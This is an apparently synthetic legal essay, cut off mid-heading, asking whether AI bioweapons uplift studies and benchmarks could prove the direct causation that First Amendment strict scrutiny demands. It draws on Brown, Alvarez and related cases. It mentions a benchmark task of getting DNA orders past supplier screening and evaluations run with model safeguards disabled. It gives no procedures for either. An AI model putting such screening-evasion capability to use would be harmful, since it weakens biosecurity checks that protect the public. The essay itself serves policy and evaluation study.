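# Can AI Bioweapons Uplift Studies Prove the Direct Causation That Strict Scrutiny Requires?

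## The legal test and what an uplift study measures

Uplift studies test whether people with access to an AI language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, do better on tasks related to biological or chemical weapons than people without it. Developers run them to decide how tightly to guard a new model, but in the United States they could also become evidence in a constitutional case. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer a language model that gives users detailed help toward a biological weapon. A developer sues before the law takes effect, arguing that the state is censoring speech. The state responds with an uplift study in which researchers gave half of the volunteers the model and the other half only the internet, set everyone the same task, and found that the half with the model did better. The court would then have to decide whether that result proves what the Constitution requires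 the state to prove.

The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real bill. In May 2024 the California senate passed Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill for the most capable AI models. Three law professors, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), wrote in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that it would forbid the release of a model that users could easily induce to give detailed instructions for making a bioweapon. Critics were already calling the bill unconstitutional. The governor vetoed it that September, so no court had to decide whether it was.

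### What the state must prove

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. American courts apply their most severe test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict protected speech for its content. They presume such a law invalid and uphold it only if the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test, and in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Justice Gorsuch, writing for eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, repeated an older warning that such restrictions will rarely be permissible. Courts apply a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, to laws that burden speech only incidentally or without regard to its content. Under that test, the government must show that the law's means are substantially related to an important interest.

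The hypothetical law restricts a model's answers based on their content, so a model may explain how vaccines work but not how to make a weapon. If those answers are protected speech, the law is subject to strict scrutiny.

Nobody would seriously dispute that preventing a deliberate epidemic is a compelling interest, but that does little to help the state defend a restriction, because the dispute is over the evidence connecting the two. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about holding the Medal of Honor, four U.S. Supreme Court justices considered the government's interest in the medal beyond question and still found the law against such lies unconstitutional.

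Part of that evidence must establish an **actual problem**, meaning a real harm that needs solving, not a conjectured one. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors, required the state to identify such a problem specifically and show that curtailing speech was actually necessary to solve it. California believed its harm was already occurring, whereas the sponsors of a bioweapons law fear an attack that may never have happened with a model's help. The *Brown* majority had no reason to explain how a state proves a problem of that kind. The relevance of an uplift study therefore depends on how a court defines the problem. If the problem is attacks, the state needs evidence that attackers use models or soon will. An uplift study bears directly on the problem if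 the court defines it as untrained people now being able to get competent help toward a weapon.

The state must also prove a **direct causal link**, and here the two cases point at different things.

The "direct causal link" in *Brown* runs from speech to harm. Justice Scalia used the phrase to describe what California admitted it could not show between violent games and injury to minors. California argued that it could rely instead on a predictive judgment, meaning a legislature's forecast of harm from incomplete evidence. The majority rejected this argument because the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

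In *Alvarez*, Justice Kennedy cited *Brown* but moved the causal link, requiring it between the restriction imposed and the injury to be prevented. Only three justices joined him. Justices Breyer and Kagan agreed that the law was invalid but applied intermediate scrutiny, so Kennedy's version never had a majority. It is still a fair reading of *Brown*'s demand that the restriction be actually necessary. *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence* (Calvert and Bunker, 2013) calls the causal-link requirement a "proof-of-causation doctrine" and examines how it fits a theory of free speech as a marketplace of ideas.

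Showing that speech causes harm does not show that restricting it prevents harm. Suppose a model's answers help people plan an attack, but anyone can download an equally good model from a foreign company for free. The state can satisfy *Brown* because the speech contributes to the harm, but it fails under *Alvarez* because would-be attackers switch models and the restriction prevents almost nothing. The *Alvarez* claim is more demanding. A ban can hardly prevent a harm to which the speech contributes nothing, so the state must still show that contribution, and it must also account for whatever people would use instead.

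Neither opinion defines "direct". The missing definition matters much more for a weapon than it did in the case about a medal, because several difficult steps and someone's decision to commit a crime come between the model's answer and the injury.

### Whether strict scrutiny would apply

Lawyers disagree about whether this test governs AI models at all. They argue separately about a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, and its outputs, the text that a user reads. The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that the weights of a language model are pure speech, because developers make them out of speech and select the training texts with the sort of editorial judgment that the Supreme Court protected in a 2024 case about social media feeds.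 He thinks weights can be speech even though nobody can read them, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM either. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases his argument about outputs on the reader's rights. He points to a 1965 decision protecting an American's right to receive communist propaganda from China, and asks how the same person could lack a right to receive information from a language model. *Chiles* gives this side some recent support. The majority would not let Colorado avoid demanding review by calling a counsellor's talk a "treatment", and it recalled that a federal ban on expert advice to foreign terrorist groups had needed strict scrutiny too. But courts have long been more lenient toward limits on instructions, and Paradis accepts that a law against AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs or for murder-for-hire would have doctrinal support. This matters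 for the invented law, because instructions for a weapon look similar.

Salib and colleagues argue that neither model weights nor model outputs are protected speech. In their view, weights express nobody's message because no human writes them or can read them. Outputs don't either, because developers build these models to say nearly anything, including things that neither the developer nor the user has ever thought. Salib and colleagues would treat a model as a tool for expression, so a safety rule for it would usually face intermediate scrutiny. Writing alone in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib says that if outputs did count as protected speech, the safety laws most likely to work would struggle in court. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes weights as mainly machine-readable instructions, while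 Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, base their argument on a model's lack of any intention to communicate. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider protection likely for a model's algorithms and for text that people use a model to write, but unlikely for weights. A state could also invoke one of the historic exceptions to free speech protection, such as speech integral to criminal conduct or speech presenting a grave and imminent threat, though Kennedy warned in *Alvarez* that a restriction based on the latter is most difficult to sustain. Courts have barely begun to address these questions. In 2025 a federal trial judge, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, was not persuaded that words strung together by a language model are speech, and the parties later settled. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, still treated the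 status of weights as an open question this April.

This section assumes that a court applies strict scrutiny to what a model tells its users. That is the hardest standard for the state's evidence to meet, and the one under which direct causation matters most. The evidence would still matter if Salib's side won. Under intermediate scrutiny, as Atkinson and colleagues note, the government must still show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation will alleviate them in a direct and material way. But the legislature would have more room to make predictions.

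### What an uplift study measures

**Uplift** is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance on a task, measured against a stated comparison. If a share *p₁* of people succeed with the model and a share *p₀* succeed without it, researchers can report the difference, *p₁ − p₀*, or the risk ratio, *p₁ / p₀*, where 1 means no uplift.

The **baseline** is what the comparison group may use, such as the internet alone, an older model, or a rival model that anyone can download. The choice of baseline can change the result substantially. In an invented example, 30 per cent of people succeed at a task with a new model, 10 per cent with the internet alone, and 25 per cent with a free rival model. The new model's risk ratio is correctly reported as 3 against the internet alone and as 1.2 against the rival model.

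These comparisons answer different legal questions, however. A comparison with the internet alone bears on the claim in *Brown*, because it measures what a language model's answers add. For the claim in *Alvarez*, the right comparison is with whatever people would still have once the law took effect. If the law binds every developer and users can't get around it, that may well be the internet alone. If it binds only the companies with the largest models, or doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded, the right baseline is the best model still available, and a headline figure of 3 overstates what the law would achieve. A state that relies on a single trial has probably made only one of these comparisons.

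**Red-teaming**, in which experts deliberately probe a model for dangerous abilities, usually lacks a baseline. Salib and colleagues describe how a regulator might use it. Safety experts would try, with creative prompting, to get a model to design a novel bioweapon, and a model that did so would fail the test. Such a test can show what a model will produce for skilled users, but it cannot show uplift, because no one has measured how the same experts, or anyone else, would have done with only a search engine and a library. An alarming red-team result is therefore compatible with an uplift of zero or a very large one.

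A **randomized controlled trial** includes a comparison group and assigns people to groups by chance. If volunteers chose whether to use the model, the keener or more technically able ones might choose it more often, and they might have done better anyway. Random assignment spreads such traits across the groups, apart from chance imbalances that statisticians can estimate, so researchers can attribute a remaining difference in results to the model. This is the main attraction for a court, because Scalia objected that nearly all of the video game research rested on correlation, and a well-run randomized trial is the standard remedy for that problem.

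A trial's findings cover only the people, model version and task it tested. Many participants are **novices**, people with little or no relevant training, though studies define the term differently. Many uplift studies also switch off the model's **safeguards**, the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. Researchers have a good reason to do this, since they want to know what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. But the trial then tests a product that the developer may not sell, and the developer could fairly ask how much harm its own safeguards had already prevented before the state passed any law.

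Uplift studies also never test the real task, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon and count how many succeed. They use a **proxy task** instead, a safer task that stands in for the dangerous one, such as writing a plan for experts to grade or handling a harmless virus. Randomization does not make the proxy resemble the real task. Even a trial that establishes causation flawlessly needs a separate argument for that resemblance.

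### From access to harm

The distance between a proxy task and a catastrophe is easier to judge as a series of steps. Someone gains access to a model, which gives them better knowledge or a better plan. The plan leads to success in the laboratory, the laboratory work leads to a weapon, the person attempts an attack with it, and the attack does harm. Each kind of evidence covers a particular part of this chain.

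| Step | What researchers can observe | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | What the model itself can produce | Benchmarks (sets of test questions put to the model) and red-teaming |
| Better knowledge or plan | People's answers to test questions, or experts' grades for their written plans | Studies of novices answering questions; controlled trials of written plans |
| Laboratory success | Whether people complete practical procedures with harmless materials | Trials in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle physical biological materials |
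| A weapon | No lawful experiment reaches this step | Histories of past weapons programmes and attacks |
| Attempted attack | What people tried, when someone detects it | Criminal cases and developers' reports of misuse |
| Realized harm | Deaths and injuries after the event | Past attacks; risk models, which estimate the steps nobody can observe |

Controlled experiments stop at the third row. The evidence below it comes from history, investigation and estimates, none of which has a comparison group. If "direct" means that the state must demonstrate every step by experiment, no study of any kind can qualify. If it means that the state must demonstrate one step rigorously and support the others with sound inference, the outcome depends on how strong that inference is.

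A model that doubles the number of workable plans may not double the number of laboratory successes. The chance that a person who sets out to cause harm succeeds is the chance of a workable plan, times the chance of laboratory success given such a plan, times the chance of a weapon given that success, and so on. Suppose that 1,000 people set out without a model, that 100 of them produce a workable plan, and that 10 of those succeed in the laboratory. These numbers are invented and greatly overstate the attackers' chances. Now suppose that everyone has a model, and that it raises the number of workable plans to 200. If the extra 100 planners are as capable in the laboratory as the original 100, 20 people succeed there and the risk ratio stays at 2. But the model may mostly have helped people who can't carry out their plans. If only 2 of the extra 100 succeed, the total is 12, and the risk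 ratio for laboratory success is 1.2.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. If a model also answers questions at the bench, and so raises the success rate there from one in ten to one in five, the total becomes 40 and the ratio becomes 4. A trial of written plans cannot distinguish these cases. A laboratory trial that randomizes people at the outset can distinguish them, up to the point where the trial stops, because its final count includes the effects of both the plans and the bench work.

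Neither design measures how many people would attempt an attack in the first place. Trial participants attempt the task because researchers ask them to, whereas real attackers decide for themselves. Access to a helpful model might lead some people to try who would otherwise have been put off by the work, or it might make no difference to people who already had enough information. The number of attempts could matter more than any risk ratio, and a state would need other evidence to establish it.

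## How courts have weighed scientific studies in speech cases

The U.S. Supreme Court has come closest to judging an uplift study in *Brown*, where the science concerned violent video games. In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of such games to minors, with a fine of up to $1,000. Game companies sued before the state could enforce the ban, much as the developer does in the invented case, and won in the trial court and on appeal. In the Supreme Court, California had to defend both the law and the psychological research it relied on.

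### The research in *Brown*

California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link and relied instead on its legislature's prediction, which was based on conflicting studies. The majority therefore never had to say how much proof such a link requires. Under the rule that ambiguous proof is not enough, a state loses when the scientific evidence is inconclusive, even if its fears later turn out to be right.

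Most of the research came from the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, noted that nearly all of it was correlational and quoted the appeals court's finding that most of the studies had "significant, admitted flaws in methodology". Violent games and aggression can be correlated because the games make children aggressive or because aggressive children like violent games, and a survey of who plays what cannot easily show which is true. Scalia added that every court to consider these studies had rejected them.

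Other studies tested players straight after a game, and Scalia objected to what the researchers had measured. Children who had just played a violent game reported feeling more aggressive, or made louder noises for a few minutes, than children who had played a nonviolent one. In one study they were more likely to complete the word "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Scalia thought common sense might have predicted that result, and that preventing it was not a compelling interest. He also wrote that proof that the games cause minors to act aggressively "would at least be a beginning", which suggests that even a well-established effect on behaviour would not have been enough to prove California's case. A randomized controlled trial answers the objection about correlation, but not the objection that the measured outcome is trivial or remote from the harm.

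Scalia then assumed that Anderson's conclusions were correct but still found them inadequate, because the effects were small and no different from those of other media. Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that violent games had about the same effect as violence on television. He also admitted that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played games rated suitable for all ages, or looked at a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, so the majority found the law underinclusive, meaning that it left out things that do the same harm, and thought this "alone enough to defeat it". In the terms of an uplift study, California had measured the effect of violent games against the wrong baseline. It could show at most that the games had some effect, but it needed to show that they had a larger effect than everything it left unrestricted.

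The last objection concerned the harm that remained despite the game industry's voluntary rating system. According to the Federal Trade Commission, about 20 per cent of those under 17 could still buy games rated for older players. Justice Breyer thought closing that gap was a compelling interest. Scalia replied that the government has no such interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". That remark could matter a good deal where companies already run safeguards. But Scalia was writing about teenagers buying games, and a one-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe may matter more.

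### Two justices who doubted the majority's approach

In dissent, Breyer read the same science and would have upheld the law. He too applied strict scrutiny, but he framed the test as whether a law's harm to speech is out of proportion to its benefits. He considered this restriction modest because a parent could still buy a child any game.

He cited longitudinal studies, which follow the same children over time, and laboratory experiments that randomly assigned players to violent or nonviolent games. He also cited surveys, brain imaging and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One meta-analysis from 2010 had concluded that playing violent games was "a causal risk factor for long-term harmful outcomes". This evidence fairly challenges the description of the research as nearly all correlation. To answer the experiments, the majority has to rely on its other objections, that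 the effects were small, minor in kind and also found with other media.

Breyer listed studies on both sides in two appendices. He said that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to say definitively who was right, so he relied on professional bodies that had it. In 2000 six medical and psychological associations had jointly stated that more than 1,000 studies indicated a causal connection between media violence and aggressive behaviour in some children. The American Psychological Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics later issued statements about interactive games. Breyer considered this enough for a court to defer to the elected legislature.

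Scalia replied that because Breyer had admitted he could not say whether the studies on his side were right, the state had not met its burden. He added that most of the research Breyer cited was outside the record. The two justices disagreed less about psychology than about who should win when qualified experts disagree and a judge cannot tell who is right. Breyer would have given the benefit of the doubt to a legislature backed by professional associations, while the majority gave it to the speaker.

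Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because its definition of a violent game was too vague. He expressed no view on whether a better-drafted law would survive. He did object to the majority's confidence about a new technology whose effects might become apparent only with time, and thought legislators might be better placed than judges to assess them. People would read the decision, he warned, as barring any regulation without "supporting evidence that may not be realistically obtainable given the nature of the phenomenon". Alito was thinking of children and immersive games, but the warning fits biological weapons better, since no lawful experiment can observe the final harm. (Justice Thomas, the other dissenter, argued from parental authority and did not rely on the studies.)

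### Thin evidence in *Playboy* and *Alvarez*

Much of *Brown*'s reasoning comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* (2000). A 1996 federal law required cable companies carrying sexually explicit channels either to block the signal completely for non-subscribers or to show those channels only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Congress was worried about "signal bleed", in which imperfect scrambling let pictures or sound reach homes that had not paid for the channels. Most cable companies chose the night hours, so even adults who wanted to watch could not do so for two-thirds of the day.

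The government lost because it could not show how much signal bleed there was, though nobody denied that it happened. Its evidence at trial was a handful of complaints spread over 16 years. When the trial court asked for something more specific, an expert produced a spreadsheet estimating that 29.5 million children in 39 million homes might see or hear the bleed. No one checked the estimate with a survey or a field test, and the trial court discounted it. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, distinguished between saying that millions of children are at risk and describing "the true nature and extent of the risk". He also reasoned that if millions of children really were watching these images, he would have expected more than a few complaints.

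That inference has limits, because silence about a rare and secret crime is less informative than silence about signal bleed, an everyday nuisance that parents could report.

Kennedy also weighed ambiguous data in the same opinion. Another part of the 1996 law let any household ask its cable company to block a channel free of charge, and fewer than 0.5 per cent of subscribers did so. The government took this as proof that blocking on request did not work and that it needed the stricter rule. But the low figure could also mean that few people knew they could ask, or that few had a problem. The trial court found the government's explanation and the last one "equally consistent" with the evidence, and Kennedy concluded that "the tie goes to free expression".

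Kennedy also found almost no supporting evidence in the legislative record. A senator had added the provision on the floor, with no committee hearing and little debate. Kennedy wrote that Congress need not compile 10,000 pages in every case or delay acting on a real problem, but that the government must offer "more than anecdote and supposition". Four justices dissented, including Scalia.

In *Alvarez*, the U.S. Supreme Court had no scientific evidence to weigh. The government argued that false claims to military medals dilute the public's regard for the real ones, but Justice Kennedy's four-justice plurality found no evidence that this happens. The plurality also faulted the government for not showing why ridicule was an inadequate remedy, given that people had mocked Alvarez online and in the press. The government therefore needed evidence about less restrictive responses as well as about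 its own restriction.

In a legal blog post, Tushnet (2016) asked what Kennedy's requirement of a causal link between restriction and injury adds, given that the restriction must already be necessary to achieve the government's interest. Logically, it probably adds little, because a restriction that prevents nothing can hardly be necessary. But in practice, it makes the government present evidence about what happens once the law is in force.

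### Where the justices have accepted predictions

California took its argument in *Brown* from *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), a case about rules that required cable companies to carry local television stations. Congress had predicted that many stations would fail without the rules. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the rules did not depend on what the stations broadcast. Justice Kennedy wrote that courts owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress" because legislators must forecast events and may not have complete empirical support when they do.

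Even this less demanding test required real evidence. In 1994 the justices sent the case back for more fact-finding, and they upheld the rules only in 1997. By then the record ran to tens of thousands of pages and included three years of hearings from before Congress passed the law. Under *Turner*, a judge asks whether legislators drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and doesn't have to agree with their predictions. The *Brown* majority refused to apply that deference to a law that restricts speech based on its content.

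A year before *Brown*, however, the Supreme Court upheld such a law on incomplete proof in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the precedent that a government defending a weapons law would most want to use. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign organisations that the State Department has designated as terrorist. Support includes training in a specific skill. It also includes expert advice, which the statute defines as advice "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge", as quoted in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact*. American citizens and groups wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group fighting the Turkish state, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations.

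In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the government argued that the ban on material support for terrorist groups concerned conduct and needed only intermediate scrutiny. The majority disagreed, because whether these plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. It upheld the ban under "a more demanding standard", which Breyer, in *Brown*, counted as strict scrutiny.

The majority accepted a link between lessons in international law and terrorist attacks without any study to support it. It reasoned that help of any kind frees resources for violence, strains relations with allies such as Turkey, and lends a group legitimacy, which helps it recruit and raise money. A group might also open negotiations to buy time before renewing its attacks. The evidence consisted of a formal finding by Congress that any contribution to such organisations furthers their terrorism, an affidavit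 from a State Department official who agreed, and the groups' own histories, including a PKK insurgency that had killed more than 22,000 people.

Breyer and two other dissenters wanted specific facts showing that this teaching would support attacks. The majority called that "a dangerous requirement" because the law was preventive and information about such threats is hard to obtain. It said the government "is not required to conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle", but it also said that it was not abdicating its role and that the evidence before it was persuasive.

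Much of this would help a state or Congress in a weapons case. The material-support law restricts technical instruction because of its content, as a weapons law would. Its purpose is to prevent attacks that nobody can stage as an experiment. The majority accepted inferences about steps that no one could observe, and some of those inferences were longer than the one from a workable weapon plan to an attempt to use it.

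The ban upheld in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* covered only speech directed to, or coordinated with, groups that the speaker knew to be terrorists. The majority said that it "in no way" suggested a ban on independent speech would be valid, even if the speech benefited terrorists. A language model answers millions of people, almost none of whom belong to a designated group. The majority also declined to suggest that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations. It deferred to Congress and the executive branch because of their expertise in foreign affairs, which a state legislature could not easily claim. The justices also knew that the PKK was violent, whereas a weapons law would apply to unknown users whose intentions are the main uncertainty.

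Scalia and Kennedy were in the majority in both *Humanitarian Law Project* and *Brown*, so they presumably saw no conflict between accepting an affidavit about terrorism and rejecting studies about video games. Breyer cited *Humanitarian Law Project* in his *Brown* dissent as an example of deference under strict scrutiny, and Scalia's opinion did not address the comparison. The justices have not since explained when each approach applies.

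The Supreme Court took the deferential approach furthest in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), though it applied an easier test than strict scrutiny. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the platform or lose access to the American market. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to make TikTok hand over users' data, because China had better ways to collect intelligence. The justices did not require proof that China had ever done so. They accepted Congress's inference that it might, because the inference was reasonable and rested on substantial evidence, and the record described years of Chinese efforts to gather data on Americans. The justices relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence that the government had filed.

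They reached this result under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that protecting data has nothing to do with what people say in their videos. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar writing in the ABA Journal, connected the deference to the national security setting, but the opinion takes its general rule from *Turner* and adds the extra respect for "informed judgment" from *Humanitarian Law Project*. A state could rely on the *Turner* rule only if a court found its law content-neutral.

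The appeals court had gone further. It assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law anyway, accepting the government's concerns about data collection and about China's covert manipulation of what users see. The decision is a rare example of a speech law surviving strict scrutiny based on a forecast about national security, but its value as precedent is uncertain because the justices affirmed on the narrower ground. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he thought it served a compelling interest and was properly tailored. He pointed to a record built over years of study and to long negotiations in which the government had considered alternatives and found them inadequate.

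### Social media studies since 2024

Most of the recent disputes of this kind have concerned state laws that limit minors' use of social media. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has brought many of the lawsuits, and the states usually rely on research linking social media to anxiety and depression.

*NetChoice v. Reyes* (2024) is the most direct application of *Brown*. Utah had required social media companies to check users' ages and to switch off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling on minors' accounts. Robert Shelby, the chief federal trial judge in Utah, found that the law singled out social speech and was therefore content-based. He applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law while the case continued. He wrote that the state had given no evidence of "a clear, causal relationship" between minors' use of social media and poor mental health.

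The record contained one report to that effect, a 2023 advisory from the U.S. Surgeon General, and Shelby found it more cautious than Utah had claimed. The Surgeon General wrote that there were ample indicators of risk, but also broad scientific agreement that social media can both benefit and harm young people, and that no one had yet done robust independent safety analyses. Shelby also objected, as the Court had in *Brown*, that the law was underinclusive, because minors could still encounter the same addictive features on other kinds of websites. The ruling shows that a government takes a risk when it cites a report for more than the report supports, but because Utah offered so little evidence, it does not show how a judge would treat a full record with experts on both sides.

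Florida's law, which barred children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms with certain addictive features, fared better on appeal. A trial judge assumed that the state's interest was significant but blocked the law in June 2025 as too broad. That November, a divided federal appeals court let the state enforce it during the appeal. The majority considered the law content-neutral because its coverage depended on the platforms' features and how long young people used them, and therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. Utah and Florida had similar concerns about similar features, so much of the difference in outcome came from the level of scrutiny.

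The Supreme Court avoided the evidentiary question in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites under intermediate scrutiny.

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Colorado defended its ban on conversion therapy for minors with studies of harm and the views of medical associations. Conversion therapy is counselling that aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Supreme Court majority did not weigh that evidence under strict scrutiny. It held that the lower courts had applied too lenient a test to talk therapy and sent the case back to them.

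An earlier case suggests how such a record could fare under strict scrutiny. In December 2012 a federal judge in California applied *Brown*'s test and blocked the state from enforcing its conversion therapy ban against the therapists who had sued. He thought the studies questionable and scientifically incomplete, and he noted that they might not have included minors, the only people the law protected. An appeals court later upheld the ban by treating the therapy as professional conduct, but *Chiles* has largely ruled out that reasoning for therapy consisting only of talk.

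### Critics of the causation rule

Calvert and Bunker note that no Supreme Court free speech decision before *Brown* had used the phrase "direct causal link". Their main criticism is that the rule doesn't suit every kind of injury. A quantitative, empirical standard made some sense in *Brown*, which concerned injuries that psychologists can at least try to measure. A year later, *Alvarez* applied the same standard to damage to a medal's reputation, an intangible injury that is hard to imagine any study proving.

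This criticism applies only partly to biological weapons. Calvert and Bunker's argument concerns injuries that cannot be measured, whereas deaths in an epidemic are tangible. But nobody can run the experiment, and nobody should want enough actual attacks to support a statistical analysis. A demand for empirical proof can therefore be unreasonable either because the injury cannot be measured or because measuring it would be morally unacceptable.

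*Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court* makes a criticism closer to the weapons case, suggesting that the *Brown* majority set the bar for social science "perhaps too high". It contrasts Scalia's opinion with one he wrote two years earlier in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about a federal agency's stricter policy on swearing in broadcasts. There, Scalia accepted that some propositions have "scant empirical evidence" behind them, and that nobody could demand a long controlled study that deliberately exposed some children to indecency and shielded others.

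The inconsistency arises because in *Fox* the Court asked only whether the agency had acted rationally under administrative law, a much easier test than strict scrutiny. Still, Scalia's point about impossible experiments does not depend on the level of review, and the government could quote it in a weapons case. The article recommends that researchers tell lawmakers and judges plainly when their science can and can't resolve a question about harm, and that they abandon work that does not generalise to the real world or has no legal relevance.

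### Defects that courts have named

The objections below come from the rulings described above. Some concern a study's design, and others concern how a government used the study.

- Correlation in place of causation, and flaws of method that the researchers themselves admit (*Brown*).
- An outcome far removed from the harm, such as a completed word or a loud noise standing in for violence (*Brown*).
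- An effect too small to matter, or one that closes only a marginal gap left by voluntary measures (*Brown*).
- An effect no larger than that of things the law leaves alone (*Brown*, and the Utah ruling on social media).
- Competing studies, with no sound basis for a judge to prefer the government's (*Brown*).
- The wrong participants, as when a law protects minors and the studies may have included none (the 2012 California ruling on conversion therapy).
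- An estimate of how many people could be exposed, with no survey or field test of how many are (*Playboy*).
- A handful of anecdotes offered as proof of a widespread problem (*Playboy*).
- Data that fit the government's explanation and a harmless one equally well (*Playboy*).
- A government claim stronger than the conclusion of the report it cites (the Utah ruling).
- Evidence that nobody put before the legislature or the trial court (*Playboy* on the legislature, *Brown* on the court record).
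- No evidence that the restriction would prevent the injury, or that a milder measure would fail (*Alvarez* on both, *Playboy* on milder measures).

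## Benchmarks, expert probing and novices answering test questions

Developers' safety reports on new models rely heavily on tests of knowledge. Researchers count a model's correct answers to test questions, or ask experts to probe it for dangerous information. These tests are inexpensive, and a laboratory can repeat them for every release. But they measure something far removed from harm, much like California's studies in *Brown*, which measured how players completed words and how loud a noise they made.

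### Models tested alone

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, published with colleagues in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions about laboratory methods and why an experiment has failed, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a new language model, describes the test as measuring "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Beam's developers left out 172 of the 279 questions because they require images, so Beam's score is not comparable with that of a model that took the whole test.

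Each question lists four to ten statements. The test-taker gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 possible combinations and ten allow 1,024.

The experts who set the human score had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could use any resource except AI or their colleagues, and averaged about 22 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of them on questions in their own specialties. That figure ranks o3 against the experts but doesn't measure how often it was right.

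Scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, got about 61 per cent of the questions fully right. The model did equally well on a newer version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, so skill at exploiting the format probably does not explain the result. However, it scored only about three points higher than the previous model, and it did worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio also excludes refused questions from its scores, and it tested a version of the model without the filters that block biological requests. The 61 per cent therefore measures what the model knows, and a member of the public would get less from the model.

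Comparing these scores with experts' scores does not measure uplift. A model that outscored every virologist could still add little if novices could not follow its answers, and a model might help a novice a great deal even if it scored below the experts.

The scores do give a court some evidence about whether users could switch models. The Beam report gives results for 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Beam scored highest at 61 per cent and the lowest model scored 48.3 per cent, while the experts scored 31 per cent. If a law covered only the top few models, users could switch to another that also outscored the experts.

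Newer benchmarks test whether a model can carry out a task. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are language models with software tools such as web search and a program for running code. It has three tasks: designing DNA fragments, programming a laboratory robot, and getting a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. A computer program marks the work against fixed criteria and gives partial credit. Each of eight models attempted each task ten times. For comparison, 9 to 13 biologists with doctorates or similar experience tried each task, with five hours and no AI.

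| ABC-Bench task | Experts (mean) | Best model | Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA fragment design | 33% | 100% | 75% |
| Screening evasion | 22% | 78% | 44% |
| Laboratory robot | 20% | 100% | 73% |

Claude Opus 4.6 earned the perfect score for fragment design, but it refused more than half of the attempts, and the researchers left those refusals out of the score. Several of the strongest models refused the screening task every time. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, rarely refused. Its results matter most for the causal link in *Alvarez* because it is a free alternative that outscores the experts.

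Liu and colleagues suspect that their test format understated what the experts can do. The experts had to write code, whereas a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool, and several lost marks for programming mistakes. With so few experts, a ranking against them is also coarse. The researchers also ran code from an older OpenAI model on a real robot with harmless DNA, rather than only in simulation, while a person loaded the scripts and passed error messages back to the model. All three attempts worked. Nobody tried the same job without a model, so the demonstration shows ability but doesn't measure uplift.

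A judge would also want to know what score is too high, and developers do not always have an answer. An outside firm tested how much of a simulated multi-week laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it did not yet have a threshold for "concerning uplift" on that test. Without a threshold, a high score does little to prove an actual problem.

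Developers can act on such evidence even when it is inconclusive. When OpenAI released an agent version of ChatGPT in 2025, it applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution. Its *chatgpt agent* safety report says the company did not have "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe harm. A company may restrict its own product despite that uncertainty, but under *Brown* a state that restricts speech bears the risk of uncertainty.

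The state would also depend on the developer's account of how it ran each test, because a score reported without its method would be easy to attack in court. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined which parts of the method were described and which were omitted in three of the more detailed reports from that spring, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

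### Experts probing a model

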